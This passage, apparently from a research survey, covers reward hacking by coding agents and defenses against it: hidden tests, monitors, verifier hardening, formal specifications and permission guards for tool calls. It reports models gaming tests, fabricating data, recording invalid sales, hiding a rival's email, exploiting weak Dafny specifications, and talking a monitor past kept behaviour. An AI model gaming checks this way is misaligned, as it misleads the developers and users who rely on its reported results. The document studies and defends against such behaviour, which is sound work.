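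Hiding the tests looks like the strongest measure partly because of how the experiment was designed. An agent can hardly match an arbitrary wrong value that it has never seen. Ordinary test suites are more often incomplete than wrong, and hiding them doesn't add the missing tests. GenProg's empty list would have passed the same tests if they had been hidden. Hiding tests probably lowers honest performance because tests also help an agent interpret a vague description.

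Developers can also try to catch cheats afterwards. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared ways to detect gaming on LiveCodeBench problems. A language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases, and extra tests the agent had not seen added very little. Judging is harder in large programs. The monitors Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on LiveCodeBench, but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. In one case, an agent kept behaviour it had been told to fix and explained this as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation.

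### Eight settings, most of them outside programming

In a May 2026 study of reasoning models, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for gaming beyond test suites. Three of their eight settings involve coding: the data-entry task with the empty file, and two sets of LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong test each. In three others, a customer-service agent can withhold a rating link from angry customers, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale, and an email assistant can hide a message recommending a rival assistant. The last two are sets of multiple-choice questions that offer high scores for bad answers.

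Forgetting the rating link is not gaming, so the researchers subtract the rate at which an agent omits it for friendly customers. An agent that omits the link for 30 percent of angry customers and 10 percent of friendly ones has a gaming rate of 20 percent. Grok 4 had the highest average rate across the settings, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Sonnet 3.7 was among the worst models on the one-off SWE-bench tasks, so a low rate in one set of situations does not reliably predict a low rate in another.

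The additional reinforcement-learning training increased gaming in all four pairs of open models. Rates rose by an average of 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. The models had trained on automatically graded mathematics and coding problems, where they may have learned to game. But part of the rise may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the data-entry task to cheat. More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed more at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning.

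Explicitly telling models not to use the relevant exploit almost eliminated invalid sales but made much less difference on the LiveCodeBench problems. Permission to skip an unsolvable task cut the rate of fabricated data entries to below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7 percent. Across the three impossible settings, that permission strongly reduced gaming by OpenAI and xAI models, but had little effect on the other models' gaming or slightly increased it. This agrees with the result for Opus 4.1 in ImpossibleBench, which another team developed independently.

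The instructions in this study named the exact exploit the researchers were measuring. Developers rarely know which exploit a deployed agent will find, so their own warnings will probably be less effective.

### Repairing the code that awards the reward

Instructing an agent not to use a loophole leaves the loophole in place. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tried to close the loopholes instead. To see how common they were, the researchers told three frontier models to pass 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without doing the work. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22 percent. On the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0, they succeeded on 47 of 89.

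The repair begins by moving the grading to a separate workspace and copying across only the files the grader needs. Two language models, an attacker and a fixer, then take turns:

```
repeat:
    attacker:  reads the grading code and tries to earn full marks
               without doing the task
    fixer:     changes the grading code, the agent's workspace or the
               list of files the grader accepts, to stop the attack
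    keep the change only if
        a reviewer finds that the task still means the same,
        the known honest solutions still pass, and
        a fresh agent can still solve the task honestly
```

On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, a relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the repairs over as many as 15 rounds. Three stronger models then attacked the result. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded before and after the repairs:

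| | Honest attempts | Attacks without the grading code | Attacks after reading the grading code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% → 92.5% | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% → 91.2% | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% → 79.1% | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% |

Repairs by the weaker model therefore held up fairly well against stronger attackers that could not see the grading code, but much less well against those that could. Separating the grader was enough to reduce Opus 5's success rate without the code to 30.1 percent. With the code, Opus 5 still succeeded in 96.1 percent of attempts after separation, so nearly all the improvement in that case came from the later rounds. The repairs also depended on the weak attacker being able to see the code. When the researchers removed that access, Opus 5's final success rate with the code was 91.2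 percent.

Repeated rounds of attack and repair matter because a repair often exposes another weakness. On one task, the attacker first replaced the tests. When the fixer blocked this, the attacker interfered with the tool that compared the results, and later it fabricated answers for the tested cases. When the fixer instead made a single repair based on up to 15 attacks collected beforehand, with checks to protect honest solutions, Opus 5's attacks still succeeded 83.3 percent of the time after it read the code.

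The three conditions for keeping a change protect honest agents. Without them, Opus 5's attacks with the code succeeded less often, at 57.5 percent, but its honest success rate fell to 71.2 percent. Even with the conditions, honest success rates sometimes fell noticeably. On SETA, a set of automatically generated tasks, Gemini's fell from 92.5 to 84.5 percent.

It is uncertain which column best predicts what would happen in training. An agent in training may never read the grading code, but it can learn a good deal about the grader from the rewards it gets after each of thousands of attempts. Zeng and colleagues did not train an agent on the repaired tasks. They also told their attackers to cheat, so the rates measure the ability to cheat rather than how often a model would cheat unprompted. GPT-5.6 Sol judged which successes, including its own, were cheats. The researchers chose tasks that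 the weak model could already solve and for which they had honest solutions to replay. Developers will often lack such solutions for the harder tasks they want to train future models on.

### Proving a task broken before the agent starts

Better grading code doesn't help if the task itself is contradictory, as in ImpossibleBench. SpecGuard looks for such contradictions before an agent sees the task. One language-model agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean, the proof language that DeepMind used for Signal. A second agent translates the tests, and a third connects the two translations. Lean's kernel then checks a proof of this statement:

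```
there is no program f such that  Spec(f)  and  Tests(f)
```

In the example about primes, the specification gives "true" for 7 and the altered test requires "false", so no program can satisfy both. The proof is easy because the specification can be run and the tests use particular values. The hard part is translating the description and the tests accurately.

Biyani and Dvijotham compared SpecGuard with a judge that took a majority vote of five verdicts from a language model. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the SWE-bench tasks were:

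| | SpecGuard | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the conflict | 57.0% (51.1% with a proof) | 60.2% |
| Declares a contradictory task sound | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on sound tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Cost per task | $0.26 | $0.84 |

Biyani and Dvijotham emphasise that SpecGuard wrongly clears contradictory tasks nearly five times less often than the judge, although the judge found slightly more of the conflicts. When SpecGuard can't find a conflict, it usually gives no verdict, whereas the judge clears the task. If developers also held back every inconclusive task, they would stop about 92 percent of the contradictory tasks, but also about 24 percent of the sound ones. With a different model, Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard found 72.8 percent of the conflicts.

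A certificate proves that the two translations contradict each other, but it shows that the original task is contradictory only if the translations are faithful. This is another instance of the specification gap. Biyani and Dvijotham inspected the translations behind 60 certificates and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the description did not specify, so the right answer was "inconclusive". SpecGuard still issued certificates in 32 percent of its runs on such tests. It may have taken the missing rule from the existing code, which Biyani and Dvijotham say is not an authority on what the designers intended.

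SpecGuard was also tried on 22 real conflicts from public software projects. It found nine, eight of them with a proof, wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on 12. This is encouraging for a first attempt on tasks not selected for ease of translation, but the set contained no sound tasks, so it doesn't show how often SpecGuard would raise false alarms in everyday use.

SpecGuard cannot detect tests that are merely incomplete, because a correct program still passes them. A developer who wants to know which incorrect programs would also pass has to look for cheats directly, as Zeng and colleagues did, or use mutation testing.

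### Why one kind of check may not be enough

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Verification Horizon* that a reward for coding agents needs three qualities that are hard to combine. It must be practical to use at the scale of training, reflect what users want, and hold up as the model gets better at gaming it. Tests scale well and are fairly hard to game, but they capture only a small part of what users want. Language-model judges also scale well and capture more, but a stronger model can learn to exploit them. Human experts can judge what users want and are hard to fool, but there aren't enough of them to grade millions of attempts.

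The researchers, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tried four kinds of reward. When they used tests to grade software repairs, some agents looked up the published solution. The 4.3 percent of attempts in which this happened passed 72.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.0 percent overall. The tests could not detect the lookups because they check only the finished code. The coding-tool company Cursor has measured a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 91 to 82 percent under a stricter set-up. Cursor found such gaming far more common in newer models than in older ones, though GPT models did not show the same rise.

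Wang and colleagues added a monitor that read the full record of each attempt during training and penalised suspicious behaviour. A reviewing model regularly looked for new tricks and added them to the monitor's list. The averages over three versions of SWE-bench were:

| | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passes with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
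| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Anyone looking only at the test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. The improvement in honest passes is large, but the same monitor both penalised the cheating and counted it, so a model that had learned to cheat in ways it did not recognise would also appear in the first row. A separate monitor, or people who had not seen the list of patterns, would have to check the final model.

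The other rewards had different weaknesses. When a judge graded web pages from their code and screenshots, models wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. A judge that operated the page in a browser avoided this because it scored what the page did. User feedback comes from the people whose intent matters, but it is mostly uninformative. After the opening request, 76.6 percent of users' replies were neutral and 3.5 percent were positive.

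Long tasks, such as writing a whole project from a description, are the hardest to grade. Biyani and Dvijotham list SpecBench, a 2026 benchmark of such tasks, with EvilGenie among studies of coding environments that agents can game. The description leaves many details open, and different programs fail in different ways, so a fixed test suite cannot anticipate them all. Wang and colleagues used another agent to inspect and test each project. At first it often read the code without running it, and it sometimes repaired the program it was supposed to grade or made excuses for failed tests. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four programs in 67.4 percent of cases, up from 57.9 percent, but even more detailed instructions lowered this to 59.6 percent. The researchers identified the best program by running the original project's tests, so these figures measure agreement with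 tests that capture only part of what users want.

From these results they conclude that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", and that developers must keep improving their checks as models improve. That seems right for open-ended work such as designing a web page or a whole project. But they call reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They cite the theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which doesn't show that training will find the policies a proxy ranks wrongly.

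The argument also has exceptions. When a program sorts numbers, a checker can quickly confirm that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. No wrong output meets both conditions, so even a stronger model cannot exploit them unless it can tamper with the checker. When someone can write conditions like these, a proof can replace the tests.

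## AI-written programs checked by a prover

A coding agent that must prove its program meets a specification, instead of passing tests, can no longer succeed by handling only the test inputs. But if the specification is weak, the prover will still accept programs that nobody wants.

Much of the research uses Dafny, the language from the sorting example, which marks preconditions with `requires` and postconditions with `ensures`. This program returns the larger of two numbers:

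```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
{
  if a > b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

Dafny's prover checks that the last three lines satisfy the second for every pair of integers. The program is correct, but the specification is too weak. A program that returned the larger number plus one would also satisfy it, because nothing requires m to be one of the two inputs. The line `ensures m == a || m == b` would add this requirement.

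### Training on the prover's verdict

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the prover's verdict as its reward. The model practised on 618 programming problems, and Tan kept another 265 for evaluation. Each problem came with a description in English, a Dafny specification and an empty program body for the model to fill in. The model made eight attempts at a time, and each attempt earned one of three rewards:

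```
1.0   the program compiles, the prover accepts it, and a cheating check finds nothing
0.1   the program compiles and the check finds nothing, but the prover does not accept it
0     anything else
```

The cheating check looked for obvious tampering. It compared the preconditions and postconditions with the originals, so the model could not swap in easier ones. It also rejected two Dafny commands that can let an incorrect program pass: `assume false`, which adds a contradiction from which any statement follows, and `{:verify false}`, which switches verification off.

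The average reward on the evaluation problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Tan reports this as a rise from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but programs that merely compiled earned some of that reward. The prover must have accepted between 53 and 58 percent of programs at that peak, which is still a large gain.

Tan then read the model's answers to five evaluation problems that the training software had logged, and found three ways in which the model earned reward without doing what the training was for. In a problem called Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was that the result must not be negative. The model returned 0:

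```
precondition:   ValidInput(n, k, L)
program:        result := 0
postcondition:  result >= 0
```

To check this program, the prover puts 0 in place of the result and tries to prove the following:

```
for all n, k and L:   if ValidInput(n, k, L) then 0 >= 0
```

This is true for any n, k and L, so the prover correctly accepted the program. The cheating check also correctly passed it, because the model had not changed the specification. The fault was in the specification, which did not state what the answer had to be.

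In the second case, Farm-area, the specification included a helper function that calculated `a * b - a - b + 1`. It required the program's result to equal that function's value, so the model simply called the function. Unlike the cowbell program, this one gives the correct answer and would satisfy someone who only wanted the area. But it defeats the purpose of the training, which was to teach the model to work out programs for itself.

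The third loophole came from the reward of 0.1. The model drifted towards templates that compiled, whether or not the prover accepted them.

Five problems are too few to show how common each loophole was. In Tan's log, though, the model's answers quickly became much shorter and then hardly changed from one checkpoint to the next. This pattern may be a warning sign that a developer could notice without reading every program.

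### Better specifications make learning slower

To remove the loopholes, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a wider collection of Dafny problems for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the English description, and for how much of the answer the specification gave away. Of the 2,334 problems, 1,149 passed the filter, including 196 of the 677 from the same source as the original ones. The filter also removed problems that were too easy, so not every rejected problem had a bad specification.

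The same kind of training worked much less well on the filtered problems. The average reward on evaluation problems reached 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. A model that always wrote programs that compiled but never satisfied the prover would score 0.1, so the final reward may come almost entirely from the third loophole.

Part of the explanation is that this training method compares the attempts at one problem and makes the better ones more likely. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. With a simple pass-or-fail reward and a chance p of passing on each attempt:

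```
chance that the eight attempts differ  =  1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

p = 0.50:   99%
p = 0.01:    8%
```

A weak specification is easier to pass, so a model early in training can learn more from it than from a good specification of a hard problem. Filtering removed many of the loopholes, along with much of what the model had been learning from.

Tan next trained a larger model, which could try each problem up to four times and saw the prover's error messages after a failure. The share of filtered evaluation problems that it solved rose from 5.4 to 31.1 percent. The thesis's abstract compares the 31.1 percent with the earlier 9.7 percent, but Tan acknowledges that the model, the reward and the number of attempts had all changed. The error messages seem to have helped little, since only 3 of the 90 successes in the logged evaluation runs came after a failed attempt. Tan also accepts that the automatic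 checks can't detect every weak specification, so some of the solutions counted in the 31.1 percent may still exploit loopholes.

A model has fewer opportunities to game a specification when it has less to write. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that repairs failed proofs in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The program and its specification are fixed, and the model supplies only the proof. A success therefore shows that the model can prove the statement it received, even if that statement isn't worth proving. One of the test sets contains 67 tasks, filtered from Dafny programs translated into Verus. Yang, Sun and colleagues warn that people may "confuse verifier-passing with correct intent".

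### When the model also writes the specification

Most people who ask an AI system for a program don't write formal specifications, so the system may have to write the specification as well. It can then choose one that is easy to satisfy. The extreme case is the postcondition `ensures true`, which any output satisfies, so every program that finishes without an error passes. The precondition `requires false` has a similar effect, because the prover considers only valid inputs and this precondition rules out all of them.

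An empty specification also makes the rest of a program harder to verify. When one Dafny method calls another, the prover uses only the second method's specification, not its code. If Max's specification were just "true", nobody could prove anything useful about a program that depended on its result.

Some conditions look meaningful but rule nothing out. In an introductory example, Yang and colleagues give a function that takes a natural number n and requires n ≥ 0, which is always true because natural numbers are never negative. This is harmless in a precondition. But if a function returns a natural number, a postcondition that the result is at least 0 is equivalent to `ensures true`.

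Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, trained models to write better specifications. The model receives a finished program without its specification and has to supply one, along with any invariants the prover needs. The reward has four parts:

```
0.05         the answer contains Dafny code in a usable form
0.15         the code compiles
0.30         the prover accepts it
up to 0.50   the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects
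```

The model gets no reward if it changes the program, uses `assume` or writes an obviously empty specification. Without the last rule, `ensures true` would earn 0.50 for passing the prover, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn only 0.20. The model could then settle on empty specifications and take a long time to learn anything better. An empty specification disguised well enough to escape the rule would still earn 0.50.

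A language model suggests inputs, the program produces outputs from them, and a language model then proposes wrong outputs to replace the real ones. One example is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. Specification A requires a non-empty list and states that the result is at least as large as every item. Specification B allows an empty list and adds that, for a non-empty list, the result must be one of its items.

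| Input | True output | Wrong output | Specification A | Specification B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | allows | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | allows | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty list | −1 | 99 | allows | allows |

The prover would accept both specifications. A rejects one in four wrong outputs and gets a total reward of 0.625, while B rejects three in four and gets 0.875, so the model is still rewarded for improving a specification that already passes the prover.

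### What SpecRL achieved

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 232 fairly long programs held out from training. With eight attempts per program, their largest model produced a prover-accepted specification for 16.8 percent of them, up from 11.2 percent before reinforcement learning. The share of wrong outputs rejected, which they call completeness, rose from 21.4 to 27.0 percent. The abstract gives these gains as 49.96 and 26.46 percent, which are relative increases from low starting points. GPT-5.1, a much larger general-purpose model, did better on the first measure, at 22.8 percent, and slightly worse on the second, at 26.3 percent.

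Average completeness on single attempts was 24.3 percent, although the prover accepted only 10.4 percent of the specifications, so the average must include specifications that failed verification. A specification can reject wrong outputs by rejecting right ones too, and `ensures false` would reject them all. The reward therefore counts rejected outputs only after the prover has accepted the specification. When the researchers trained a smaller model without the reward for verification, its completeness rose from 22.2 to 29.4 percent, but the prover accepted fewer of its specifications than before reinforcement learning.

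One example shows what the tests add. A method searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false. The specification supplied with the benchmark requires only that the item exists if the method returns true. A method that always returned false would satisfy this specification, which rejected only 2 of the 8 wrong outputs. A model trained with a different reward, which gives full marks once a new specification implies the supplied one, added a rule about the first item in the list, and its specification rejected 5. The model trained with SpecRL wrote a specification requiring the method to return true exactly when the item exists, which rejected all 8.

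Huang and colleagues point out that the tests compare the specification with the program, not with what anyone wanted. If a program meant to return the largest number in a list returns the first one instead, its outputs still count as correct. The right answer could then appear among the outputs counted as wrong, and the model would earn a higher reward for a specification that rejects it.

### Proving that code and specification match

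SpecRL's tests sample the outputs that a specification should reject. *VeriEquivBench*, a set of 2,389 programming problems, tries to cover them all with a proof. Dafny's ordinary check shows that the code does what the specification allows. A second check asks whether the specification allows anything else. For the Max program, it would be:

```
choose any m with   m >= a && m >= b
value := Max(a, b)
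prove               m == value
```

The proof fails because, when a is 1 and b is 2, m could be 5 while Max returns 2. Adding the condition that m must equal a or b makes the proof succeed. A successful proof shows that the code and specification match on every valid input, but a failed one is less conclusive, as with other proofs.

Many specifications in three previously published sets of Dafny programs did not pass. The pass rate was 76.2 percent for DafnySynthesis, 61.3 percent for CloverBench and 43.1 percent for DafnyBench, though DafnyBench's developers had not aimed for complete specifications.

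Models that had to write both code and specification from an English description did much worse. On a set of newly composed problems, the best model, GPT-5, produced a matching pair for only 2.65 percent, even with four attempts at each. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the low rate is weak evidence about current models, but how it passed is still relevant. Its matching pairs often simplified the problem and did not do what the description asked. For Max, a model could write `ensures m == a` and a program that always returns a, which match each other but give the wrong answer whenever b is larger.

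### Certificates of strength and weakness

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, developed a method that can show that a specification is *strong*, meaning it allows exactly one output for every valid input, or *weak*, meaning it allows more than one for some input. To show strength, their tool calls the program twice with the same input and has Dafny prove that the two outputs are equal. Because Dafny uses only the specification when it checks a call, the proof succeeds only if the specification allows a single output for each valid input.

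To show that a specification is weak, the tool looks for a second program that also passes the prover and an input on which the two programs give different answers. For the first version of Max, the second program could return the larger number plus one, and the input could be the numbers 1 and 2. The tool finds such programs by making small changes to the original, as in the mutation testing of payment contracts, and by replacing the whole body with something trivial. It then runs both programs on up to 200 inputs.

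The tool exposed a weakness in a specification that *VeriEquivBench* had labelled strong. The specification was for a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. As in the cowbell problem, its only postcondition was that the result must not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest allowed step of 1, the original program returned 462 and the tool's replacement returned 0. The prover accepted both programs.

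The tool settled 3,570 of 3,910 methods by itself. Silva and colleagues completed four more by hand and gave the remaining 336 to an agent running Claude Sonnet 5, which produced a certificate for every one for about $90 in total. They did not have to trust the agent, because a separate checker confirmed that the original program and specification were unchanged, banned commands such as `assume`, and reran the proofs and programs. This task leaves an agent little room for gaming because "allows only one output" is a formal statement that a prover can check.

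Of the 3,910 specifications, 3,323 (85 percent) were weak. Among *VeriEquivBench* files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70.2 percent) were actually weak. That figure probably overstates how often a model's attempt at a full specification is weak, because the study covered only programs that Dafny could verify, and a program is easier to verify against a weak specification. People had labelled the 218 methods from DafnySynthesis, and 19 of the specifications they called strong were also weak.

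A specification can be weak on purpose, but accidental weakness also occurs outside benchmarks. Silva and colleagues cite IronSpec, a 2024 project that found ten faults in the specifications of six verified Dafny systems. In each case, the prover accepted an incorrect program.

### Bringing in the plain-language description

A proof that code matches its specification doesn't show that either matches the original request. *Clover* (2023) added that request as a third element, written as a *docstring*, a short plain-language description kept with the code. Its checks rest on the idea that if code, specification and description agree, it should be possible to reconstruct one from another. For example, GPT-4 writes new code from the specification alone, with the method's name hidden so that it can't guess the purpose from a word like "Max". It also writes a new specification from the description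 alone, and new descriptions from the code and the specification. GPT-4 compares two descriptions by answering "yes" or "no" to whether they describe exactly the same behaviour.

This would have a good chance of catching the program that always returns a, since a new specification written from "return the larger of two numbers" would conflict with `ensures m == a`. But a language model judges whether the descriptions agree, and *VeriEquivBench* reports that such judgements have high error rates. Also, if the description is ambiguous and GPT-4 interprets it the same way each time, all three elements can be consistent with each other without matching what the user meant.

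| Method | What it compares the specification with | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| SpecRL's tests | Wrong outputs based on the program's own behaviour | A specification that faithfully describes a faulty program |
| *VeriEquivBench*'s equivalence check | The program, on every valid input | A matching program and specification for an easier problem |
| DafnyCert | Itself: whether it allows more than one output | A specification that demands one wrong answer |
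| *Clover* | The program and a plain-language description | A misreading shared by all three, or an error by the judge |

### Checking the specification against what someone wanted

People have to make the remaining judgement, and they often get it wrong when they only read the specification. *Clover* had found faulty specifications in five of 50 expert-written programs sampled from DafnySynthesis. *VeriEquivBench* found nine more programs with ambiguous specifications or errors in the code, and reports that attempts to fix all 14 succeeded for eight. These were short textbook programs.

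*VeriEquivBench* proposes translating the finished specification back into plain language so that the user can confirm it. This helps people who can't read Dafny, but the translation can introduce errors. When Grok 4 translated specifications that had passed the equivalence check, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 83 percent of the translations successful. A user who approves an unsuccessful translation has approved something that the prover never checked. In the main experiments, Claude also did the confirming instead of a person, so they don't show how well people would do.

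Specific cases may be easier to judge. DafnyCert's certificates of weakness would provide suitable cases, although Silva and colleagues used them to correct benchmark labels. Someone who has never seen a formal specification can say whether the ladder needs 462 new rungs or none, and their answer shows which outputs the specification should exclude.

This works only if the specification allows more than one answer. With `ensures m == a`, there is only one, so the user would have to notice that Max(1, 2) returns 1. A few examples that the user writes down before the model starts, such as Max(1, 2) = 2, would expose that mistake. These examples test the specification rather than the program. They can still miss a mistake that affects only other inputs, and the prover would then enforce that mistake on all of those inputs.

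## Permission rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent that books flights or moves money chooses each step as it goes, so a prover has no finished program to check in advance. The agent acts through *tool calls*, structured requests that name a tool and its inputs, such as "cancel reservation 123". Developers can put ordinary code between the model and its tools to check every proposed call against written rules and run it only if the rules allow it. This is much like a shield for a reinforcement-learning agent, except that people usually write the rules directly instead of computing them from a model of the environment.

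Putting the rules in a model's prompt reduces violations but does not eliminate them. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes designed to provoke violations. The model made forbidden calls in over 98 percent of episodes without the rules in its prompt, and in 13 to 15 percent with them.

An agent's tools may not stop calls that break policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's written policy. Its airline tools will cancel a booking even if the policy forbids it. With GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, 78 percent of failures left the database in the wrong state without an error message.

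### A rule in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. Their first example concerns bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger   Transfer
check     !is_to_family_member
enforce   user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Suppose a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob. If Bob is the user's son, the condition is false and the transfer goes ahead. If the agent has picked a new colleague called Bob, the program pauses until the user confirms. Other rules can stop the agent, run a preset action or tell the model to reconsider. Somebody has to write the condition, which is an ordinary function that returns true or false, and keep the list of family members up to date.

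Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. A simulated household robot carried out up to 79 percent of the hazardous tasks in some categories without the rules and none with them, though its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. The rules also kept a simulated self-driving car within the law in all eight scenarios tested.

For agents that write and run code, the paper reports that the rules stopped over 90 percent of unsafe programs, but the detailed counts are less clear. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run in response to risky instructions. That is 79 percent, or 91 percent without two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the flaw in question. When the researchers reviewed the flagged programs, they judged about one in six harmless. Every instruction in this test was risky, so the test does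 not show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

The rules added very little delay. Loading a rule took about 1.4 milliseconds and checking its conditions took another 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds per task. These figures exclude the time spent waiting for a person to approve an action.

OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules, which caught 87 percent of the risky programs that it had not seen as examples. Some of its rules were too broad. One was meant to stop the robot from pouring liquids when the result would be unsafe, but it banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a houseplant.

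### Harm prevented and work blocked

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, measured both kinds of error on 152 recorded agent runs, of which 72 broke a written policy and 80 did not. They compared their own system, VIGIL, with AgentSpec, with a system called Progent that allows only listed calls, and with a language model acting as judge:

| System | What it examines | Violating runs caught (of 72) | Harmless runs blocked (of 80) |
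|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The next action | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | The next action, against a list of permitted calls | 40 | 47 |
| Language-model judge | The whole run | 48 | 5 |
| VIGIL | The whole run so far | 69 | 8 |

Progent blocked 59 percent of the harmless runs and 56 percent of the violating ones, so on this set it did no better than chance at separating the two. The policies rarely listed every safe command, and Progent blocked any command they didn't list.

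AgentSpec did poorly because many of the violations were spread over several steps. In one run, the policy required the agent to validate an estimate of a car's motion before using it to detect moving objects. The agent calculated the estimate and used it without validating it, although each call it made was permitted. VIGIL keeps a record of earlier calls and uses a prover to check the next call against the rules and that record. On another benchmark, where a single call usually reveals the violation, AgentSpec caught 97 percent of violations and VIGIL caught 99 percent.

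Li and colleagues selected the runs and designed VIGIL for violations of this kind, so an independent test might show a smaller advantage. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that every such system is introduced with its own benchmark, and it found no significant effect from the checks it tested.

VIGIL also uses a language model to translate policies into rules, and some of its false alarms came from translation errors. One policy restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar. The translated rule omitted the word "bulk", so VIGIL blocked an agent from moving a single appointment.

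The cost to honest work depends heavily on what the rules permit. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote policies in Lean, the proof language used for Signal. Their program decides each call as follows:

```
allow the call   if   at least one permit covers it
                 and  every requirement that applies is met
                 and  no prohibition applies
                 and  the rules could be evaluated without error
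```

The last line means missing information leads to a refusal. Reddy and colleagues made the opposite choice and let the call go ahead if one of their checks crashes. That avoids blocking customers because of a programming error, but it leaves them unprotected when a check crashes.

Sankar and colleagues proved that their program allows a call only if the policy does, for every policy and every history of earlier calls. On τ²-bench, agents without the program made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, and agents with it made none. When the program explained each refusal, agents completed 70.9 percent of tasks, compared with 72.7 percent without the program, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

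The same program blocked far more legitimate work on a second benchmark, in which attackers try to slip the agent harmful instructions. Direct attacks succeeded 57.9 percent of the time without the guard and 5.9 percent with it, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. The policy there let agents read records but not change them, so tasks that needed a booking or a payment failed. In telecoms, where few tasks need changes, the success rate of attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent, and success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75 percent.

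Blocking a call during a legitimate task can be correct. *TACT-Bench* (2026) ran two guards on 1,242 episodes without an attack. One intervened in 2.6 percent of them, each time stopping a call that the task did not authorise. The other intervened in 24.7 percent, often only holding a call until the agent had completed a step such as getting confirmation. In 101 episodes, however, it blocked a call that the agent was entitled to make and never approved it, and 100 of those episodes failed.

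Checks can even help agents finish their work. Reddy and colleagues added four checks to the airline tasks, and each check explained its refusals so that the agent could try something else. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. In a smaller test, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent. Nearly all the improvement for GPT-4o-mini came from the check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another check was right only 5 percent of the time, which could not be seen from the overall success rate.

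Counting only the unsafe actions stopped can be misleading. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which enforcement stopped up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5 percent of tasks ended both safely and correctly.

### Proving properties of the rules

Permission rules are also code, so they can contain mistakes. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a framework that uses a prover called Z3 to find mistakes in rules written in the Common Expression Language (CEL). CEL is used to write conditions such as who may run a program on a company's servers.

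In one of Google's examples, an engineer writes a rule on the assumption that every request uses either a low port or a high one. A port is a number that directs network traffic to a particular service on a computer. The engineer asks the prover whether the condition is true for every port. The prover looks for an exception, which means a number that makes the opposite condition true:

```
condition:        port > 1024  or   port <= 80
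its opposite:     port <= 1024 and  port > 80
solution found:   port = 81
```

The engineer has overlooked the 944 ports from 81 to 1024, including 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic.

A unit test runs the rule on an input someone chose. An engineer who believes that ports are either low or high will probably test ports such as 22, 80 and 8080, and all three pass. Testing 443 would expose the error, but an engineer who had thought of 443 probably wouldn't have made it. Random inputs don't depend on the engineer's assumption. A hundred ports drawn at random from the 65,536 would include at least one overlooked port about three times in four. Random inputs work much less well when an error depends on an exact combination of several inputs.

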